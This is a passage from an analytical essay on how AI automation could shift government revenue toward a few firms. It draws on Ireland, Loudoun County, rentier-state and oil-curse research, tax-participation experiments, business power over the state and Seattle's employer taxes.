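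The government's main precaution was to set up two savings funds in 2024. The larger, the Future Ireland Fund, receives 0.8% of GDP each year until 2035, and the government cannot draw on it before 2041, according to *Future Ireland Fund*, a guide from the NTMA, the state agency that manages it. The NTMA's *Future Ireland Funds* reports that the fund had received €12.5 billion by the end of 2025. That equals about eight months of excess corporation tax. The fund may help with pensions in the 2040s, but it cannot cover a budget shortfall in 2029.

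The state also plans to borrow some of the money it saves. Between 2026 and 2030 it intends to put €73 billion into the two funds and the social insurance fund, but it expects surpluses of only €28 billion. The Irish Times' *Borrowing to save* (2026) explains the reasoning: the Future Ireland Fund should earn about 7.5% a year, while ten-year borrowing costs about 3.5%. The watchdog calls this a bet. If share prices fell, the fund could lose money in the same year that technology companies paid less tax.

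Ireland's revenue, excluding excess corporation tax, has fallen to its lowest share of national income in more than 20 years. The government has cut value added tax for hospitality and adopted few of an official commission's proposals for broader taxes, according to The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of 'Jenga budgeting' with spending increases* (2026). The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026) calculates that the government will save only one euro in six of its corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. The council warns that if half the excess were lost and spending kept growing at its recent pace, the national debt could be put on an unsustainable path.

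Relying on corporation tax has worked so far. The Irish Times reported in *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) that receipts reached a record €10.8 billion in November 2026, helped by strong technology earnings and a new minimum rate of 15%. This success adds to the problem, because each good year makes it harder to argue for raising other taxes.

### Loudoun County and the limits of both cases

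Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. It taxes the computers inside them every year as business property, so its revenue depends on how much equipment the operators install and how quickly it loses value. The owners owe the tax even in a year without profit, but revenue could fall if construction paused or operators kept old machines for longer. As this revenue grew, the county lowered its tax rate on homes. A future county board would have to ask residents for more if the data centres paid less.

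Neither Ireland nor Loudoun has gone through the change in the invented budget. Irish employment is at a record high, and the government could raise income tax or value added tax if it had to. In an automated economy, revenue from those taxes would already have shrunk by the time the automation firms had their bad year. Not every country could copy Ireland, since much of its corporation tax comes from sales elsewhere in the world. Loudoun's residents mostly earn their living outside the data centres, and the state and federal governments pay for many of the services they use. Although both cases are good evidence of how a government gets used to money from a few companies, they are weak evidence of what happens when a whole economy has little else to tax.

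### Countries that host no automation firm

How much tax a country without its own automation firms would lose depends partly on how much competition those firms face. Take again the insurers that replace claims staff paid $100 million a year with a lone developer's AI system for $90 million, of which $60 million is rent. Suppose the country taxes wages at 35%, profits at 25% and spending at 20%, that the staff find no other work, and that people spend the rest of their income in the country where they live. Leaving out the developer's costs and ordinary return, which are the same in each case, the country's tax revenue would be:

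| Who handles the claims | Tax revenue |
|---|---|
| Staff | $46 million |
| A lone developer at home | $26 million |
| A lone developer abroad | $4 million |
| Competing developers, at home or abroad | $12 million |

In the last row, competition lowers premiums by $70 million, and policyholders spend the savings. A government with a dominant developer at home therefore collects more revenue than it would under competition, while a government without one collects less. The two governments would have opposite financial interests in breaking up the monopoly.

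The foreign developer's profit is hard to tax. Under long-standing tax treaties, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, and a developer can serve insurers from computers on another continent. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* describes a two-part plan that governments have negotiated. One part would change where the most profitable multinationals pay tax, and the other sets a minimum rate. The minimum rate is already raising money for Ireland, where companies book their profits, but it does little for a country that has only their customers.

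Economists disagree about how far a country can act alone. Spencer Bastani told Transformer that much higher taxes on capital would drive it abroad unless governments coordinated worldwide, which he does not expect them to manage. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, thinks coordination is unnecessary because high-tax countries already attract plenty of investment and companies can deduct the cost of reinvesting. His argument applies better to the United States than to a country where the developer has no investment.

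A country without a leading AI developer can still tax AI services when its residents buy them, even if the seller is abroad. This fits Korinek and Lockwood's advice for stage 1, but it requires residents with money to spend. If their wages had fallen and the profits went to foreigners, they would need income from something else, such as exports that machines elsewhere could not make more cheaply. Some of these countries have such exports, such as the chipmaking machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands.

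A government that could not raise enough in these ways would have to rely on transfers from foreign companies or governments. Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that 193 countries have no developer of the most advanced AI to tax or regulate. Unlike American voters, voters in Kenya or Portugal cannot demand a share of the gains from their own governments. Leicht's evidence concerns access to AI rather than money. In April 2026, Anthropic initially released a restricted model only to selected organizations in the United States, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to widen the list.

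Leicht expects countries without leading developers to keep growing, but more slowly than the leaders, so they might never need financial help from abroad. If they did, Kenya's parliament could pass a budget that relied on an American company's payments, but it would have no legal power to collect them. If the money came from the US government instead, Congress could end it in a single budget vote, and the people who lost pensions or clinics as a result could not vote in the next American election.

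## What citizens lose when the state does not need their taxes

Citizens of a country with its own automation firms would have an advantage over those Kenyans, because they could vote on how to spend the money. But elections are only one reason for a government to listen to its citizens. A government also needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and automation could end that need.

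### Taxation and representation

In early modern Europe, wars became too expensive to fund from land rents, minting coins and selling offices, so most rulers began to tax many more of their subjects. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) summarizes the usual account, in which subjects resisted until rulers offered them more say in government, and then paid more willingly. Researchers call this *tax bargaining*. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes.

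The political scientist Margaret Levi stressed that states depend heavily on people who pay without compulsion. Suppose a shopkeeper owes $100 in tax. Collecting it costs $2 if she pays willingly, and $30 if officials have to find her, inspect her books and take her to court. The state could spend up to $28 per taxpayer on whatever made people willing to pay, such as roads, fair courts or a parliament, without losing money. If most of its money came from three companies with audited accounts, it would lose this reason to please shopkeepers.

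A state's need for workers and soldiers can have a similar effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI spreads, argues that economic competition gave governments a reason to build schools and mass armies gave them a reason to extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments needed to invest in education and the rule of law. The paper credits that investment with much of the two countries' move to democracy about two generations later.

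Taxation does not always lead to representation. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) notes that the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence of this in the Middle East, where heavy taxes led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. Other scholars object that the usual account treats taxation too much like a contract and understates the coercion involved.

The theory also claims both that taxpayers have power because they can withhold money the government needs, and that paying tax makes people care more about how the government spends it. These claims are easy to confuse, but automation could take away people's power to withhold money even if they cared about the budget as much as ever.

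### How rentier states avoid the bargain

Hossein Mahdavy gave the term *rentier state* its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in a 1987 book. Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that receives its rents directly from foreigners, and where only a few people help produce those rents while the rest distribute or spend them. An automated country would fit the definition in that few people would produce its income. Whether it met the rest of the definition would depend on whether its firms sold mainly abroad and whether the state owned them. If the state did not own them, it would have to collect its share in tax, which is harder than selling its own oil.

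Researchers have proposed several ways in which oil money might protect a government from its people:

- The government collects little or no tax, so people have less reason to demand a say.
- It buys support with public jobs, subsidies and free services.
- It keeps business groups, unions and charities weak or dependent on it, which leaves few organizations able to press for change.
- It pays for a stronger army and secret police.

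Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes can treat them very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study welfare in oil states, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each kept the same autocrat throughout. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear losing power. A government that does not need taxes may therefore still build hospitals if it has another reason to keep people content.

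### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government, including those of rich democracies, in the position of an oil state. Under what they call the *intelligence curse*, powerful governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once income comes from AI.

Suppose educating a child costs the state $150,000 and raises the tax she pays over her working life by $250,000. A finance minister with no interest in her welfare would still fund her education. If machines will do her job, the state loses that $250,000, and the minister could raise more revenue by spending the $150,000 on power lines for data centres. Companies would likewise have less reason to train staff or pay them well.

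Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to work the wells, staff the ministries and protect its rulers, and it has to plan for the day when the oil runs out. AI could do all of those jobs, and it would not run out.

Drago and Laine are convincing about the lost incentive, but the deep cuts to public services that they expect governments to make do not follow from it. A government that faces elections has good reason to protect payments on which most voters live. Even an autocrat may pay to prevent a revolt, as in Oman. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless, so the autocrat would no longer have that reason to pay. Their reply is more about control of the police and the army than about taxes, and it does not apply to a democracy whose elections still work.

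Kulveit and colleagues consider the whole state, and they do not assume that anyone tries to seize power. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper and their rivals were adopting it, and each step would make some group of people less necessary. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and a government has to be careful with the communities they come from. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply a harsh rule. If machines did this work, parliament and elections could continue as before, but the government would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

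### Why redistribution can move the problem to the state

Taxing automation firms and paying the money out to everyone could make up for falling wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could also create a political problem. Suppose a couple together earns $80,000 a year and pays $20,000 in tax. They lose their jobs, and the government replaces their $60,000 of take-home pay with money from automation firms. They can still buy everything they bought before, but the government now pays them $60,000 a year instead of collecting $20,000 from them. It would lose no tax revenue if they emigrated, and it can threaten to cut off their income.

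The couple would depend more on the state just when it had fewer reasons of its own to look after them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that workers can strike, whereas people living on handouts have no comparable way to pressure a government.

This is a poor argument against redistribution, because without it the couple would have no income and no leverage. But it is a reason to ask who could stop the payments and how easily. The consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would not settle that question, because the couple would pay them with money the government had given them.

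### Does oil make countries less democratic?

The comparison with oil states is useful only if oil has the effect the theory claims. Ross tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and compared the score with the value of the country's oil exports five years earlier as a share of GDP. He also controlled for income, religion, OECD membership, exports of other minerals and how democratic the country already was.

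In the model, a country's score fell by about a third of a point for every ten percentage points of GDP that came from oil exports. Heavy exporters such as Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually produces little rent.

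Ross then tested possible reasons for oil's effect. When he accounted for the share of revenue that governments raised from taxes on income, profits, goods and services, the estimated effect shrank by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These rough tests suggest that the lack of taxation explains only about a sixth of oil's effect. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. The intelligence curse argument relies heavily on the lost tax bargain, so Ross's results on taxation support it less than his main result does.

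A more basic problem is that Ross mostly compares countries with one another, and Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Bad government could also cause reliance on oil, since a badly governed country may have few other successful industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid these problems by following each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. There is a hint of the same result in a footnote to Ross's own study, where he reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself.

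In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side of the debate was right about a different period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The gap was fivefold when only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person were counted as oil producers. The post-1980 effect also appeared when Andersen and Ross followed each country over time, as Haber and Menaldo had done.

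Their explanation is that governments did not have the money before the 1970s, because a few international companies controlled most oil production outside the West and kept most of the rent. Then the producing countries nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, just as oil prices soared.

Andersen and Ross also criticize how Haber and Menaldo judged individual countries. Haber and Menaldo classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as unharmed or better off, mainly because most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had made much more progress, so reliance on resources may still have slowed democratization in those 45 countries.

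Even after 1980, oil has not hindered democracy everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's work on Latin America, where oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

The dispute matters for automation because the effect seems to depend on who gets the rent. A government that owned its automation firms, or taxed away most of their rent, would resemble an oil state after the nationalizations. A government that left the rent with the firms would be more like an oil state of the 1950s. It would have less money to replace its citizens' taxes, but the companies would be rich enough to pressure it.

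Most of this research is also about why dictatorships survive. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a later review, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This does not show that petroleum turns democracies into dictatorships, which is what people in Canada or France would have to fear. The 2001 model suggests that wealth gives some protection. It predicts that a country of twenty million people that begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year will lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 points if its income per person was $8,000.

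### Norway

Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. Ross saw no sign that large oil discoveries had harmed democracy there, in Britain or in the United States. Hadshar suggests that Norway may have avoided harm because it already had strong institutions when it found oil, having been a stable democracy since 1905, and because it relies on oil much less than the countries that seem to suffer from it. She put oil's share of government revenue at about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

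She was quoting these figures from memory, and they are best read as orders of magnitude. The share changes with the oil price and differs among the Gulf states. But the gap between Norway and the Gulf is real. Ross notes that oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and several of their neighbours. In 1995, exports of oil and other fuels equalled 13% of GDP in Norway, 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait.

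The OECD's tax figures give an idea of where an automated country might fall on this scale. The table covers hypothetical cases in which corporate income tax replaces some or all of the revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, while total revenue stays the same.

| Country | Main source | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Average OECD country, 2023 | Corporate income tax | 12% |
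| Norway | Oil | about 30% |
| Average OECD country, half of labour-related taxes replaced | Corporate income tax | 37% |
| Average OECD country, all of them replaced | Corporate income tax | 61% |
| Gulf states | Oil | about 70% |
| Equatorial Guinea | Oil | about 90% |

The comparison is loose, because corporate income tax comes from many companies and the oil figures cover all government revenue, not only taxes, but it shows why the explanation matters. If strong institutions protected Norway, other established democracies might cope with a 61% share. If the low share protected it, they might be safe at 37% but in trouble at 61%. Ireland does not help show which explanation is correct, because it is also a healthy democracy near the bottom of that range, with corporation tax supplying almost a third of exchequer tax.

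The two explanations may not be separate. Norway saves its oil income in a fund and spends only part of the returns, so its government must still tax Norwegians to pay for most services. A weaker government might have spent the oil money and cut taxes. Good institutions could therefore be why Norway depends so little on oil. An automated country could save in the same way while people still earned wages, but it could not rely on taxing work once little work was left.

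Norway also differs from the feared future because Norwegians still staff the hospitals, run the ministries and earn most of the country's income outside the oil industry. Its experience is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a democracy whose government could do without its people's work.

### Do people demand more when they pay tax?

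Field experiments can test the claim that paying tax makes people follow government more closely. The clearest support comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016, the provincial government launched its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from residents and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registering property owners and asking for the money on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners had to go to the tax ministry to pay, and hardly anyone did.

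Weigel found that the visits raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. They also made residents about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or hand in a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant in Kananga about a day's household income. The effect was measured an average of eight months after the visits and showed no sign of fading over that time.

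People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who had only registered. Many of those who came to the meetings were bargaining for better services before they would pay. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion, and asked, "so why should we pay?" This bargaining fits the old European story well. The visits may also have persuaded some residents that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth talking to.

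The property tax brought in just under 5% of the provincial government's revenue. The campaign made people more demanding towards a government that barely depended on their money, which suggests that even a small tax could help keep citizens involved. But most of them had never been asked to pay such a tax before, and ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, cautions that the effect could wear off as people get used to paying. Someone in Denmark who has paid income tax for thirty years may react very differently to a change in the rate.

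*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) compared the effects of tax and windfall money in an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. One group paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard how much of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and to act against the politician in office. A later team reproduced seven of the paper's eight claims from its data and code, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's database of repeated studies.

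Paler's windfall group was less inclined than the taxpayers to look for information about how the district spent its money. But when Paler gave people this information, the windfall group cared about misuse as much as the taxpayers did. Regular, easily understood reports on spending might therefore make up for part of what citizens lose when they stop paying tax.

In Ghana and Uganda, the source of public money made no difference to whether people demanded closer scrutiny of how it was spent. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation without representation*, gave people the chance to sign petitions and donate money in support of such scrutiny. About half did so, whether the public money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. The result was the same among people who paid taxes themselves. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* reports six experiments in the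 two countries that compared only oil with aid and also found no difference.

The published version of the three-way study, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, offers two possible reasons for this result. People may not notice value added tax because it is hidden in prices, and they may feel that all public money belongs to them, whatever its source. A survey experiment in Peruvian mining districts by Alvarado and colleagues (2024) fits the first reason, as people who were barely aware of paying tax were less likely to regard tax revenue as their own.

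The Congolese results and the survey results from Ghana and Uganda may differ because a visible demand for payment rouses people in a way that a label on a budget does not. In Kananga, an official stood at the door and asked for money, whereas people in Ghana and Uganda only learned where some money had come from. If that is the reason, replacing income tax with a consumption tax could make citizens less attentive even though they still paid. But people who came to see the profits of automation firms as public property, as many Ghanaians and Ugandans seem to see oil, might watch the budget closely without paying anything.

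Kulveit and colleagues worry most about people losing the ability to withhold work or money from the government, and none of these experiments took that ability away. The experiments show that people can stay interested in how a government spends money it did not collect from them, but not whether such a government would have to listen to them.

### Pensioners and the unemployed

Most democracies let people vote whether or not they work, and no rich democracy takes the vote away from pensioners or unemployed people for paying little or no wage tax. This suggests that democratic rights do not depend on economic usefulness.

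When her interviewer raises this objection, Hadshar accepts that people support equal rights for moral as well as economic reasons, but she is not confident that the moral reasons will last. She points out that most of the world's people do not live in democracies, and that AI could change people's beliefs quickly and in odd directions. She does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote, and worries more that elections could continue while a small group made the important decisions elsewhere.

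A stronger reply is that pensioners live among workers. Most pensioners once worked and paid tax, and most workers expect to retire, so a government that stripped pensioners of their rights would alarm the people whose taxes and labour it needed. The unemployed have similar protection, since many of them will work again and many workers could lose their jobs. Individuals can therefore keep political rights today without being economically useful, but we cannot infer from this what would happen if hardly anyone were useful.

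The objection does expose a weakness in the intelligence curse argument, though. A minister who wants to be re-elected has a reason to protect pensions even if pensioners no longer pay tax. In a country where nearly everyone lived on public money, a party that promised to cut it would struggle to win. Votes could give citizens much of the influence that paying taxes used to give them, provided that losing an election still meant leaving office.

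Today, a president who lost an election and refused to leave would need soldiers to guard the palace, officials to carry out orders and millions of people to keep working. Any of these groups could refuse. If machines did most of their jobs, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate, and voters would lose their best means of enforcing the election result.

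## The bargaining power of a large funder over government

A government that can do without most of its citizens' taxes still needs money, so it has to consider what its new funders want. Companies can try to influence it with donations and lobbyists, but a large funder may get its way without spending anything on either.

### Influence without bribery

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained the bargaining power of business over government in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. In a market economy, company managers decide where to build factories, whom to hire and what to invest in. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, even if managers' decisions caused the losses. A government can forbid a company to pollute a river, but it cannot order the company to build a factory, so it has to make building attractive with low taxes, good roads or lenient rules. Blokland's *Politics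 is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom's conclusion that an official who understands this will give business a privileged position, and "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

Lindblom thought business differed from other interest groups. A church and a company can both campaign against a bill, but the company can also invest less if the bill passes. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes a 1982 article in which Lindblom argued that many reforms bring an automatic punishment. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, thousands of employers might hire fewer people without coordinating. Politicians expect this, so they don't propose the reform.

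Blokland's own example is the car factory that Tesla built in Brandenburg, a German state then known for unemployment and emigration. State ministers held friendly meetings with Elon Musk, and the project involved clearing 300 hectares of forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but it was still waiting for its final permit at the beginning of 2022, and the plant opened that March. Although the state badly wanted the factory, its planning and environmental procedures delayed it for months.

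The companies Lindblom described had power over governments largely because they provided jobs. An automation firm might employ very few people, so few jobs would be lost if it left. But the government would lose the tax revenue it uses to pay nurses and pensioners, which would give the firm the same kind of power.

### Does the state depend on investors?

*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) tests the claim that every government in a capitalist economy must protect the interests of owners, who would otherwise stop investing. Its formal model shows that the claim is false once the right taxes are in place, because investment can then continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners.

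A government could, for example, tax the profit that owners take out to spend and exempt whatever they reinvest. If the rate stays at 40%, an owner gains nothing by taking the money out early.

A tax can reduce investment before it takes effect. Suppose owners expect the 40% tax next year. If they take out $100 now, they keep all of it. If they leave it in the company and earn 10%, they keep only $66 of the $110. Many will take the money now, so investment falls. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that the state may really be dependent on owners during this period, because policies that would do no harm once in force can reduce investment while owners are waiting for them. A newly elected government would face falling investment in its first months without any new revenue from the tax. Acting quickly would help, but parliaments rarely pass tax reforms quickly.

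Such a tax also does nothing to keep the reinvested money in the country. An owner can escape it by building the next data centre elsewhere.

### Why rulers listen to people who can leave

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled a revenue-seeking ruler and taxpayers who differ in how easily they can move their assets out of the ruler's reach. The rise of parliaments in western Europe inspired the model.

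Suppose a king collects 10 from landowners and 10 from wool merchants, and both groups oppose a war he is planning. The landowners cannot move their fields, so they still pay 10. The merchants can send half their wool through foreign ports, which cuts their payment to 5. A king who cares only about revenue has a reason to give up the war if the merchants oppose it, but not if only the landowners do. In the model, taxpayers with more mobile assets can get better bargains.

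Rulers shared more power with taxpayers who could escape them than with those who could not, which makes the old exchange of taxes for representation look less generous than it sometimes does. Bates and Lien saw this as the source of both democracy and its limits, since it lets particular parts of the private sector gain control over policy. Workers today have some of the power that merchants had, because they can work less or emigrate. If most tax came from automation firms, the firms would have that power, and workers would be worse off than landowners were, since landowners at least had something to tax.

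### A worked example

In the invented budget used earlier, the state collects 100 after automation, and the largest firm pays 15 of it. Suppose that if the firm left, the state could immediately raise 5 from other taxpayers, leaving a gap of 10. Parliament is considering a safety rule for AI systems that would be worth 8 a year to the public and would cost the firm 6. The rule is worth having because its benefit exceeds its cost. The firm warns that it will leave if the rule passes.

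The firm's threat to leave is credible only if leaving would cost it less than obeying the rule. If obeying costs 6 a year, moving costs 3, and the tax is the same in its new home, the firm would leave. The government would then lose 10 to gain 8 by keeping the rule, so it drops the rule. If moving cost 9 a year, the firm would stay and obey, and a government that knew this could ignore the threat.

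The government could keep the rule and the firm by cutting the firm's tax by slightly more than 3, which would still leave the public ahead by almost 5. But tax laws usually apply to everyone. A cut of 3 is a fifth of what the firm pays, and giving every company the same proportional cut would lose the state a fifth of the 50 it collects from profits. That loss is again 10, which is more than the rule is worth. A special deal for one firm would be cheaper, but it would encourage the next firm to threaten too.

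In practice the government has to guess how costly a move would be. If the rule benefits the public whether or not the firm stays, dropping it makes sense only when the firm is more than 80% likely to leave. If the three largest firms, which pay 30 between them, threaten to leave together, the gap would be 25 and a 32% chance of their leaving would be enough. Firms that act together can therefore win with a much less believable threat.

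The decision also depends on how long the government can wait. Suppose it could replace 5 in the first year, 9 in the second and 13 in the third. If it passed the rule and the firm left, the public would lose 2 in the first year but gain 2 in the second and 6 in the third. A government that could wait three years should pass the rule, but a minister who faced an election after one year might not.

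Several things affect whether an exit threat is credible:

| | Credible | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| What would move | Profits, patents and new projects | Finished data centres and their power supply |
| Customers | Mostly abroad | Mostly in the country, which taxes sales to them |
| Other countries | Have spare electricity, skilled staff and weaker rules | Have adopted the same rule |
| Rivals | Could not replace the firm | Would take its customers and pay tax on the profits |
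| The firm's record | Has left another country over a similar rule | Has made the same threat before and stayed |

An AI company can remain influential even though its data centres make it less mobile. A company that cannot move a $20 billion data centre has more to lose from an unfavourable law, so it has more reason to help write the law. It can also still refuse to build the next data centre. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, strengthening the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

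Governments can also protect themselves from organized taxpayers. Moore (2023) describes how they do this with public spending and tax exemptions, sometimes giving up revenue they could have collected. A government facing the three firms might exempt one from part of its tax. It would lose some money, but the favoured firm would have less reason to join the other two.

### Would owners choose redistribution themselves?

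Although the firm and the public have so far wanted different things, some owners might favour redistribution because companies need customers and unemployed people cannot buy much. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines this possibility in a formal model.

In the model, people buy one of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. The technology for mass-producing each good has a single owner, who needs skilled staff to run it. When AI replaces these staff, the middle class disappears and everyone earns the same low wage for unskilled work. Saint-Paul calls the owners oligarchs and assumes that they control policy completely. They can tax their own profits to pay for a basic income, or block AI and so preserve the skilled jobs.

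Suppose each worker earns $100, and every good sells for $10 and costs its owner $5 to make. The model's equations then give these results:

| Tax on profits | Basic income per worker | Goods each worker can buy | Owners' total profit per worker, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 10 | $50 |
| 33% | $20 | 12 | $40 |
| 75% | $60 | 16 | $20 |

The owners of the first ten goods sell to everyone even without a basic income, so they want no tax. The owner of the twelfth good wants a tax of 33%, which is just enough for people to afford it. The owner of the sixteenth wants 75%.

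The outcome depends on how the owners settle their disagreement. If the decision falls to one owner who makes a luxury, that owner will typically allow AI and choose a basic income large enough for people to buy the product. But if the state cannot collect enough tax to fund that income, the luxury maker would have no customers in an economy with AI and prefers to block AI.

Saint-Paul gets a very different result when the owners compete by offering money to politicians. The winning policy is the one that gives the owners the highest total profit, which is a tax of zero (last column). The makers of necessities outbid everyone else, and workers receive no basic income. If the makers of necessities expect popular pressure to force high taxes on them after automation, they may pay politicians to block AI altogether.

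The table also shows why the need for customers is a weak reason for owners as a group to be generous. Each dollar of basic income returns to them as a dollar of sales, but they keep only 50 cents after the cost of making the goods. A single company might still gain from a basic income, because other companies would provide most of the money.

Saint-Paul's assumptions limit how far the model applies to full automation. Machines replace skilled workers, but people still earn money from unskilled work, and the basic income is proportional to those earnings. If the earnings fell to zero, the basic income would too, since the profits that pay for it come from selling goods to workers. Workers in the model also have no vote of their own.

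Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, goes further and imagines an economy in which owners need neither workers nor customers. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and assumes that AI matches people at a wide range of mental work and that robots can do much of the physical work. The most concentrated version also assumes that the best models remain too expensive for most rivals to copy.

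In this scenario, income tax revenue collapses just as more people need welfare payments. The government has to "strike a deal" with the AI sector to tax companies and capital more heavily, and in return the sector gains a good deal of power over what the state pays for. The companies could also punish opponents by denying them access to AI, which would give them leverage beyond the taxes they pay.

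Carvalho sees no reason why the owners would support a basic income. European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and revolts would have stopped production. Machines do not strike, and Carvalho, like Drago and Laine, thinks AI surveillance could help suppress revolts. A family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots that grew the family's food and cleaned its house. The family would then sell nothing and pay no wages, leaving very little to tax. Unlike Saint-Paul's luxury makers, who want to keep their customers, the family would not need any.

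This is far from the present, in which AI companies depend on sales and on investors who expect sales to grow. Carvalho also accepts that cheap models would weaken the leading developers, and that DeepSeek's R1 made this more likely. In both accounts, the owners have most of the political power from the start or soon afterwards. The accounts are useful for working out what owners might want, but not for judging whether owners would defeat an electorate that wanted something else.

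### Seattle's two taxes

Seattle has tried twice to tax its largest employers and succeeded once. The failed attempt was in 2018, when supporters of a "head tax" wanted to charge companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue about $500 per full-time employee to pay for homeless services and affordable housing. According to GeekWire's *Seattle repeals head tax 7-2*, Amazon paused construction of an office tower and said it was reconsidering a move into another large building. The mayor negotiated the tax down to $275, the city council passed it unanimously, and Amazon resumed construction. Less than a month later, the council repealed the tax by seven votes to two.

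The tax was small for a company of Amazon's size. It would have raised $47 million a year, according to The Bond Buyer's *Seattle backs away from employee tax due to business opposition*. Fortune's *Amazon just killed a tax that helps homeless people* (2018) put Amazon's share at about $12.5 million in 2019. The company had made a profit of $1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2018 alone. It seems unlikely that Amazon would have abandoned its headquarters to save $12.5 million, but a company can pause a single building project without leaving, and everyone in the city can see that it has done so.

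The council faced other pressure besides Amazon's pause. Bloomberg's *Seattle repeals per-worker tax in victory for Amazon, employers* (2018) describes volunteers and people paid by business groups collecting signatures outside grocery stores and at transit stops for a public vote on repeal. Bruce Harrell, the council president, said he had introduced the repeal to avoid months of turmoil. The council may have feared losing the vote in November as much as it feared losing Amazon's investment.

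In July 2020 Seattle passed a much larger tax, JumpStart, which took effect in January 2021. According to Harger (2026), in *Seattle, we have a problem*, it applies to businesses with a Seattle payroll above roughly $9 million and at least one employee earning more than about $194,000. The rates run from about 0.75% to 2.557%. JumpStart raised $360 million in 2024, according to Capitol Hill Seattle's *$42M surplus one year, $47M shortfall the next* (2025), almost eight times what the head tax would have raised. JumpStart is still in force.

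One reason may be its design. The head tax charged the same amount for a shop assistant as for a software engineer, which gave employers with low profit margins a reason to side with Amazon. JumpStart is based on high salaries. The pandemic also gave the city an urgent need for revenue, and the need has lasted. KOMO 4's *Seattle business group says JumpStart tax is pushing jobs investment toward Bellevue* (2026) reports that Mayor Katie Wilson credits the tax with sparing the city deep budget cuts. Harrell, who led the repeal of the head tax in 2018, later became mayor and relied heavily on JumpStart to balance his 2025 budget. The council repealed the head tax before anyone had spent the money, but repealing JumpStart would mean finding hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

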